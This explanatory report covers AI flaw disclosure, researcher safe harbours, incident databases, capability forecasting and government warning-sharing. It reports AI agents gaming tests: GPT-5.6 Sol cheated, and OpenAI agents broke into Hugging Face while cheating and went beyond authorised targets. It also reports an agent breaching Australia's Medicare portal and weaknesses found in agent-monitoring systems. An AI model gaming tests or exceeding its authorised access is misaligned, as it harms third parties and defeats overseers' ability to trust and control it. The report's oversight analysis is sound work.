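Practices for reporting AI flaws are less settled. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes them as largely ad hoc.

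### What is different about AI

Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot will tell people to stop taking their psychiatric medication if they phrase a question in a certain way. The same phrasing gets the same advice from three other companies' chatbots.

If a phrasing works on four companies' chatbots and the researcher publishes after only the first company has fixed its chatbot, people who use the other three are still at risk. Software has a similar problem when several products contain the same faulty code, but their makers can check whether they use that code. Nobody has a list of the models a phrasing works on, so somebody has to try it on all of them. Other companies may also have built the four models into their own apps without telling the public.

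A fix for a chatbot is also likely to be partial. A patch usually removes a software bug from every computer that installs it, but after a developer retrains a chatbot or adds a filter, a slightly different phrasing may still produce the bad advice. The chatbot may also give the bad advice only some of the time. If a fix cuts the failure rate from 5% to 0.1% and a million people ask such questions, about 1,000 of them will still get bad advice. It isn't obvious whether the researcher should call this flaw fixed.

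Finally, many reporting channels accept only security problems, but the medication advice is a malfunction, and nobody has broken into anything. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for NIST's May workshop, separates attacks on AI systems from harm caused by an AI system's use or malfunction.

### Who receives the report

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents. These are nine of them:

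| Channel | What it accepts | Whose systems | Anonymous reports? | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (through HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | Anthropic's | Yes | 5 |
| Google's AI programme | Vulnerabilities | Google's | No | 8–9 |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | OpenAI's | No | 6–9 |
| OpenAI (through Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | OpenAI's | No | 4 |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Any | Yes | 13 |
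| CISA | Security incidents | Any | No | 18–20 |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | Any | No | 15 |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | Any | Yes | 7 |
| OECD | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | Any | No | 7 |

The researcher with the medication flaw would have trouble with several of these channels. Anthropic's vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, and asks people to report them by email instead. Google also directs reports of harmful content elsewhere. The AI Incident Database and the OECD would accept the report, but they can't fix a chatbot. The researcher would therefore have to write to all four companies separately. Telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

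Developers don't seem to spare researchers this work by warning each other. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets a member warn the other members about a jailbreak, but the researcher can't check whether the member passed the warning on, and developers outside the Forum wouldn't receive it.

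The forms also omit useful questions. A developer needs to know which version of a model failed and whether the researcher used it through a website or another company's app, but most forms ask only for the model's name. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the researcher has published the flaw or is about to, although this largely determines how urgent the report is. Many researchers haven't heard of these channels, and some post their jailbreaks on social media instead.

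### What a researcher may test

Most leading developers' terms of service ban attempts to get around a model's safeguards, whatever the reason. A researcher who breaks the terms can lose their account and could, in principle, face a lawsuit. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted work. The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Research on a model's bad medical advice, for example, may not count as security research.

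Researchers appear to face a more immediate danger from account suspensions than from lawsuits. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports cases of researchers losing accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised other people's images. The paper has no example of a developer suing a safety researcher. The closest case is OpenAI's argument, in its defence against a lawsuit from the *New York Times*, that the newspaper's research on its model amounted to hacking.

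The paper draws much of this evidence from informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common suspensions are. It also leaves out people the rules deterred from doing the research at all. Some researchers avoid the risk of suspension by studying models like Meta's Llama, which they can run on their own computers without an account.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues want developers to make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a developer would not sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. The developer would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under copyright law, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith.

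The second promise is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, offer a transparent appeal if it suspended an account, and restore the account if the research turned out to be legitimate. It also couldn't restrict research for being against the company's interests.

In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly and delay publication, as they do with software flaws. They would also have to avoid disrupting systems or violating anyone's privacy. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop testing, report it and delete their copies.

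Both promises depend on who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024, Anthropic and Meta reserved that decision for themselves, so either company could withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues would prefer that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, or that an independent party review suspensions.

Criminals could call themselves researchers, but under the paper's proposal the protection depends on what people do, so anyone who misused a model would lose it. This works well for lawsuits, which happen afterwards anyway, but less well for account access, because somebody who got a model to help with a biological weapon would keep the information even if a reviewer later ruled against them. Approval in advance therefore seems better for the most dangerous subjects, even though it would exclude some good researchers.

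### Who has adopted the safe harbour

After reading an early draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the exact scope was unclear. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Customers that adopt it promise not to sue researchers, to make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and to support researchers whom others sue over authorised work. These promises closely match the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The announcement doesn't mention account suspensions or name any company that had adopted the safe harbour.

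Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but a version of its policy on the platform gives the company "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith. In that policy, Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows its rules. HackerOne's safe harbour also covers only the adopting company's own systems, so the researcher who found the medication flaw would need all four developers to grant protection.

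### A shared form and a coordination centre

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a 2025 proposal by 34 authors for reporting flaws in AI systems. Researchers would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and lists the developer's policies it violates. If the flaw is in a model's answers, researchers should also include how often the bad answers appear, which would help address the problem of partial fixes.

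Developers would offer researchers legal protection and pay "flaw bounties" for safety problems as well as security ones. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including developers, the sites that host models, and the makers of apps. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the publication date and handle requests for more time.

The centre would have difficult decisions to make about when to publish. If one developer fixed the medication flaw in a week and another asked for six months, publishing early would endanger the second company's users, but waiting would keep doctors and patients from learning about the risk. Waiting also wouldn't protect people who run their own copies of an open-weight model unless they installed a fixed version.

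The centre would also send reports to government agencies. This may worry developers after the Fable 5 shutdown, which came after outside researchers reportedly found a flaw.

FLARE-AI, which many of the same researchers released in July 2026, is a working version of the standard report. It has six required fields and up to 30 in total. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the researcher to the authorities instead of accepting the report, because possessing the material can be illegal even as evidence.

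FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests who should get it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design. At its launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

FLARE-AI also does less than the proposed centre would. It doesn't store reports, so attackers can't steal a collection of unfixed flaws from it. But somebody else has to negotiate the publication date and check whether all four companies have fixed their chatbots. CERT/CC does this for software and can receive FLARE-AI reports, so it is probably the most natural candidate.

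### Who pays the testers, and what developers can veto

Developers also invite or pay some outsiders to look for flaws. Bug bounties are open to many people, but the developer decides which flaws to reward. Anthropic's model safety bounty focuses on universal jailbreaks, which work for almost any request, so it would probably pay nothing for the medication flaw.

Researcher access programmes offer free use of models or deeper access to them. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that some applicants never got a reply, and that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

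Specialist evaluators get much more access, often before a model's release, but usually have to accept restrictions on what they publish.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who publishes | What the developer can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usual terms for outside assessors | OpenAI offers money or free use of its models, and some assessors decline | The assessor, with OpenAI's written approval | Findings from unreleased models and other confidential information |
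| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR's donors, with free access from OpenAI | METR, after OpenAI's review | Conclusions that depend on non-public information |
| METR's pilot with four developers, early 2026 | METR's donors, with free access from the developers | METR, without needing approval | The developer's own non-public information |
| Research on a public model without a contract | The researcher or a funder | The researcher | Nothing by contract, but it can suspend the account |

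OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI reviews the assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and never makes payment depend on the results. The excerpts let assessors disclose information when a law or court requires it, but contain no exception for voluntary warnings. An assessor who found a dangerous flaw in an unreleased OpenAI model, and suspected that Google's models had it too, would apparently need OpenAI's permission to warn Google.

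These terms haven't stopped all unfavorable findings from being published. METR (2026) reported that it caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR said OpenAI's review hadn't changed the report's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked some of the conclusions, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

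The pilot, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave METR more freedom. The companies could remove their own confidential details but had no right to approve the report. But any company could leave without METR telling the public, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good relationships with the companies affected METR's decisions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

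Independent funding doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from frontier developers' employees, but it depends on developers for access and uses a significant amount of free computing from them. It still criticizes their work. In May, METR (2026) concluded that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research.

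Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, has a more conventional conflict of interest. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It has raised money from investors and is building software to monitor AI agents, which it wants to offer first to companies that develop or use the most advanced agents. A developer could therefore be both Apollo's customer and the subject of its tests. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who may put its mission ahead of other considerations, which should help somewhat.

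In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that evaluators need to work inside developers with the same access as employees, because a test of the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident. In a similar arrangement, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. This kind of access helps evaluators find problems that outsiders can't see, but it also exposes more confidential information, which gives the developer more reasons to ask for redactions.

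### What public databases can show

Anyone can look up AI incidents that have become public. The AI Incident Database collects news stories and reports that people submit, and groups them by event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents and hazards in the news. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them by type of risk, cause and severity. Because the tracker uses the database's cases, a trend that appears in both is not independently confirmed.

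These collections are useful for showing that something can go wrong and for finding similar cases. They are a poor guide to how often it goes wrong. The number of incidents in a database is roughly

uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents that reach the database

and a news story usually reveals none of these numbers. The figures below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
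| Uses of AI | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Incidents per million uses | 1 | 0.5 |
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that reach the database | 5% | 10% |
| Incidents in the database | 50 | 150 |

The number of incidents in the database triples, even though the actual number has risen by only half and each use of AI has become half as risky. The opposite could also happen if journalists lost interest in a common type of failure.

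Charts based on news stories can also misdate incidents. Gemini got into three companies' systems in May 2026, but such a chart would show this in September.

Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, made a similar point at the May workshop. In the abstracts published by NIST, he writes that incidents in isolation "offer little insight into the probability of incident recurrence". Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon adds that current records rely on second-hand accounts and lack details about the systems involved. She recommends a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a way to submit reports confidentially.

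Mandatory reports would raise the share of incidents that reach the database, but calculating an incident rate would still require the number of uses, which developers have and journalists don't. Anthropic's search of its cybersecurity tests in July came closer to measuring a rate because the company knew how many runs it had checked.

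## Which research programmes try to foresee new risks, and how well have they done?

Incident databases describe harm that has already happened. Researchers who want to spot a danger earlier mostly use one of four methods: they trace how an AI system's ability could lead to harm, measure how fast the ability is growing, ask panels of forecasters for predictions, or rehearse a crisis.

### Tracing the steps to a harm

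In threat modelling, researchers start from a harm and work out the steps that a person, or an AI system acting alone, would have to take to cause it. They then test how much a model helps with each step.

Developers' own risk teams do a lot of the work of foreseeing new risks. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use the model scored 63%. The groups were small, and acquiring a weapon takes much more than a good plan. But Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would meaningfully help a novice, so it released the model with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had.

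Splitting a harm into steps also helps in judging a new model. A hacker has to find a flaw and then build an attack that exploits it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, assesses these abilities separately and concludes that Claude Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was uncertain. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious recorded flaws was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million of free use of the model, so the number may have risen because people were looking harder. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

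Barnett applies similar reasoning to governments. He lists 15 ways they could lose the ability to restrain AI development and shows which ones could cause or worsen others. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including progress in algorithms, which reduces the computing power needed for a given ability. He cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today, the threshold in California's law, would need a ninth of that in two years. At the high end, it would need 1/3,600, and most dangerous models would soon fall below a fixed legal threshold.

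Outside the companies, the British government is one of the main funders of this research. In 2023 it gave the task force that became UK AISI an initial £100 million. Besides testing models, AISI published a report in May 2026 on how human oversight of AI could degrade, and began working with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities.

The Frontier Model Forum counts independent research among its core purposes, and its AI Safety Fund gives grants to outside researchers. The fund started in October 2023 with just over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. Anthropic later offered free use worth about ten times as much through Project Glasswing.

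### Measuring the trend

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the best-known measurement of AI progress. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people five hours, though models usually finish much faster.

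If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. The table applies three doubling times to that figure, and then to a 40-hour working week a year later. METR (2026) published the two slower rates in January. The fastest comes from press coverage of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

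| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026, starting from 5 hours | Horizon in November 2027, starting from 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days (METR's full record) | 18 hours | 145 hours |
| 130.8 days (models since 2023) | 35 hours | 277 hours |
| 3.6 months (November update) | 50 hours | 403 hours |

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The long-run rate was therefore much too slow for 2026. This comparison is rough, because METR added much longer tasks to the test in November. For 2027, the three rates give forecasts ranging from under four working weeks to about ten.

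METR's estimate of the doubling time seems more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

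Even a steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for developers than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

People who rely on a model also need it to succeed much more than half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, noted that GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability but only 25 minutes at 80%.

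UK AISI measures hacking in the same way, at 80% reliability and with a limit on how much text a model can process. Its estimated doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7, which matters a lot for planning because it raises the implied yearly increase from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that leaving out any single model would have put the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

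A bigger problem is that AISI is running out of difficult tasks. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The test therefore can't measure how much better the next model is.

### What "seven months ahead of trend" means

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, in which scores had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview got a score that the trend wouldn't have reached until about November. Epoch AI therefore estimated that it was seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

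For an ability that doubles at a steady rate, the formula above gives

months ahead = d × log₂(actual ÷ expected)

If the trend predicts a time horizon of 10 hours and the doubling time is 4.7 months, a new model that reaches 28 hours is about 7 months ahead of the trend (4.7 × log₂(2.8)). If the doubling time were 8 months, a model would need to reach only about 18 hours to be equally far ahead. Epoch AI's index isn't measured in hours, so these figures are only illustrative.

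If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, a hospital or bank that had planned for the trend would have had seven fewer months than it expected to prepare for attacks using such a model. By restricting the release, Anthropic gave these organisations some of that time back.

### Forecasting panels and crisis exercises

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit, questions specialists alongside "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In a study published in July 2025, it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4% if AI developers also had strong safeguards and governments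 required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

Conditional questions like these are useful to officials because the answers show which policies the experts think would help. The numbers are still opinions about a very rare event, so nobody can check whether 1.5% was right.

Exercises can explore risks without estimating their probability. CISA ran two with AI companies in 2024 and used the lessons in a January 2025 playbook on how companies and the government should share information about AI security incidents. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs 60-minute role-plays about fictional AI failures. In one, described in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a data scientist discovers that a tool for detecting fake videos is biased, just as officials need it to check a video with serious geopolitical consequences.

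CISA's playbook was mainly about attacks on AI systems, but in the best-known incidents of 2026 the AI system was the source. In-Q-Tel's premise was closer to what happened. It had analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% involved no attacker. In its guidebook, In-Q-Tel also tells organisations to settle in advance who makes decisions during an incident. OpenAI could have benefited from rehearsing those decisions before the June 2026 alert about its hacking test.

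### Pooling the evidence for governments

Few governments can run all this research themselves, so several bodies summarise it for them. The oldest of these summaries is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute, with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 countries and international organisations. It assesses evidence without recommending policies. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio's team began publishing shorter updates in October 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

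The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader membership. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The United States voted against the appointments. The panel must write a summary report every year, also without prescribing policy, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. Its work could matter most to countries that have no testing institute and no access to unreleased models.

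In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force agreed to commission an American report from the President's science advisers. The report will cover biological threats and dual-use technology, the security of computers and vital infrastructure, and ways to control models and hold someone accountable for them. Stan gives no deadline for it. The report could draw on classified tests that the international bodies can't see, but the public could learn very little from it if the advisers keep those parts secret.

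These bodies rely on some of the same evidence. According to foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR's chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. METR also works with UK AISI and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. An error in METR's method could therefore reach several governments at once, and each might take the others' agreement as confirmation.

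### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI agents' progress have been wrong in both directions, and in 2025 some were too high. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published that April, predicted that models would score 85% on a standard coding benchmark by the end of August. A commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that the best score was about 75%, up from roughly 64% when the scenario came out, so models had made about half the predicted gain. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments that METR's time horizon might reach eight hours by August, but it was just over two hours.

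In 2026 the error was in the other direction. In January, Cotra's median prediction for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. By November the best horizon was about a working week, which suggests that her median was too low and that even her high estimate was about right only if progress then stopped for the rest of the year.

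None of these forecasts concerned what agents would do with their abilities. METR's June finding about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was a better clue. The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. METR hadn't predicted a break-in, and the main model involved was a different, unreleased one, but METR had identified the kind of misbehaviour that led to it.

Anthropic correctly predicted that AI models would become more capable of cyberattacks. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the company privately warned senior US officials in March 2026 that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. An unpublished company blog post also predicted a wave of similarly capable models. That soon began, with GPT-5.5 roughly matching an early version of Mythos Preview. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a perfect score on ExploitBench,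 which Epoch AI had described in June as a new benchmark still difficult enough to separate the best models.

The warning about attacks is harder to score. "Much more likely" has no number attached, and GPT-5.5's general release hadn't led to a cyber catastrophe by June. A sceptic could call this a false alarm, while Anthropic could reply that its partners had used the time to fix flaws. Both could be right, because a warning that leads people to fix flaws can prevent the attacks that would have confirmed it.

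In July 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the US Senate there was a substantial risk that, within two to three years, AI would let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. This kind of worry looked premature for the models of the time. In January 2024, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams that had used a chatbot and those of teams that had used only the internet.

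In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI decided they could no longer rule out that their best models would help a novice. Most of FRI's experts had expected AI to take until after 2030 to match the top team of virologists, but OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, before FRI had published their forecasts.

They may, however, have overestimated what that result meant. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Only 5.2% of those with AI help completed the core steps, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and later models may help more. But AI had equalled experts on a written test without making beginners much better in a laboratory. There is no public record of the kind of attack that Amodei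 described.

### Did any forecast change a decision?

The clearest cases involve tests of a finished model. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 after its biology tests, and OpenAI did the same in July 2025 for an agent it couldn't show to be safe. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what the model had already done. In each case, the company that measured the danger could also act on it, and for the biology safeguards, its own policy required it to.

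Forecasts meant for other people have had less visible effects. AISI's trend estimate reached company boards. A commentator quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* cited it while urging business leaders to act on an open letter about cybersecurity. Nobody has shown how many of those leaders changed anything as a result.

Anthropic's warning to Washington is a more discouraging example. Officials heard it in March, yet CISA still couldn't use the model in late April. An executive order meant to fix this came in June, after the danger had become front-page news. The officials apparently understood the warning, but they had no procedure for deciding who should get access or who should prepare the hospitals.

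FRI's study has had the least visible effect, even though it tested specific policies. Its finding on DNA screening supports a measure biosecurity experts already wanted, so it would be hard to tell whether the forecast persuaded anyone.

### What the methods miss

Benchmarks can exaggerate what a model can do in messy conditions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's general capability index, met the standard for Epoch's employees. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI models designed tests for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at 80% reliability, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are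 33 times longer than what models can handle inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than what they can handle inside Google.

This objection is weaker for hacking than for research. An attack either works or doesn't, so a developer can train a model on it much as it would on a coding exercise. But the hacking benchmarks have gaps too. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, points out that there are no good benchmarks for finding serious new flaws in important software, the ability that worried people most about Mythos.

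Public trends also leave out unreleased models. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, so OpenAI's unreleased research model wouldn't have appeared on the chart before it attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders who are given access to a company still can't publish everything they learn. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that progress on Anthropic's benchmarks had become 1.9 times faster, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

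A model can also change without a new release. AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed the simulated corporate attack in six of ten attempts, up from three, and finished a second network attack that no model had completed before.

The hardest risks to foresee are those that nobody thinks to ask about. A forecasting panel could have estimated the chance that an AI model would send the police a false murder tip, but only if somebody had thought to ask. OpenAI has since built a test based on the Hugging Face attack. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI reduced a known problem, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

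Some preparation doesn't depend on guessing the right scenario. Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The plan sets out what to do with the system in the meantime, whatever the cause turns out to be.

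## How do governments share warnings about AI with one another?

A company can shut down its own misbehaving AI system, but the system may already have harmed people in another country, whose government often has no authority over the company. When an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal, Australian officials depended on an American company to tell them. The US government could have warned them only if it had known about the breach, and no AI treaty required it to warn them.

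General international law gives a country in Australia's position a weak claim at best. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. A government that knew an AI agent was attacking another country's computers and kept quiet might be similarly responsible, but this argument is untested and would fail if the government hadn't known.

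Even a government that knows about a risk may prefer to stay silent. If it warns that a model can hack into power plants, it also reveals that one of its companies has such a model. Its intelligence agencies may be using the model, as the NSA used Claude Mythos Preview, and the developer may have shared its test results in confidence.

A developer's report to the EU AI Office can serve all 27 member states, which partly solves the problem of sharing warnings within the EU. Elsewhere, governments rely on voluntary arrangements, most of them less than three years old.

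### The network of testing institutes

Government bodies that test AI formed an international network in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member. In its founding *Mission Statement*, the network planned to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate", which leaves each member to decide what to pass on.

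The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name describes its work better because members mostly discuss how to test models.

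They have also run three joint testing exercises:

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1, on academic knowledge, made-up facts and use of several languages | Small differences in method could change the scores |
| First half of 2025 | Two open-weight models in ten languages | Safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and automatic graders were not always reliable |
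| July 2025 | AI agents, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking | Mostly lessons about how to test agents |

These exercises make a future warning easier to interpret. If Japan's institute reports that a model failed a hacking test, Canada's institute needs to know whether it would have got the same result. But the institutes designed the exercises to improve their methods, so the exercises provide little evidence of whether a member would quickly warn the others about a dangerous new model.

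The network met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guide to best practice that year. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guide is for outside evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, and getting a model to show its full abilities. Canada's institute separately argued for being as transparent as possible about tests while withholding details such as datasets on biological weapons or hacking. The members plan to focus on AI agents next.

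### What the institutes could tell each other

The British and American institutes have the most to share, because the companies they test include the leading developers. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes sharing information with the whole network if it is not sensitive or proprietary and if a leak could not help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If the information clearly fails either test, she would withhold it for now, or perhaps give it only to a trusted ally.

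| Information | Benefit of sharing | Danger | Thurnherr's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons about running an institute, and research plans | Other institutes avoid repeating work | Low | Share |
| Standards for testing and managing risk | Companies face similar demands everywhere and have less reason to move to a lax country | Low | Share |
| Testing software, such as Britain's Inspect | Newer institutes can contribute sooner | Low | Share |
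| Definitions of an AI incident | An international reporting system becomes easier to set up | Low | Share |
| Early research results | Less duplication and more trust | Might reveal how to make models more capable | Case by case |
| Forecasts and risk estimates | Better foresight | Might give criminals a reason to break into a model | Case by case |
| Detailed testing methods | More institutes can run the tests | Might teach attackers to bring out dangerous abilities | Case by case |
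| Test results, once the model is public | A shared view of what models can do | Might damage relations with the developer | Case by case |
| Detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers | Others can prepare for misuse of a stolen model | Might expose the developer's weaknesses | Withhold from the network |

Thurnherr would also withhold pre-release test results, access to unreleased models, and secrets such as model weights. A leak could help rival companies or hostile governments, and developers might then stop cooperating with the institutes.

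Her caution is reasonable, but it means the network wouldn't normally receive the most useful warnings. A country that hears about a model's hacking skills only after the release has lost time it could have used to prepare. She acknowledges that more detailed categories would help. Britain published results on Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still restricting access to the model, so at least some findings can be shared before a general release.

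Two governments can work together more closely than ten can. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Britain benefits from this arrangement, but a country like Kenya has no comparable one with the United States, even though it belongs to the same international network of institutes.

Thurnherr also points out that her advice depends on institutes needing the companies' goodwill. An institute that could compel disclosure would have less to lose by upsetting a developer. The EU AI Office already has such powers, but it would still have to protect companies' secrets.

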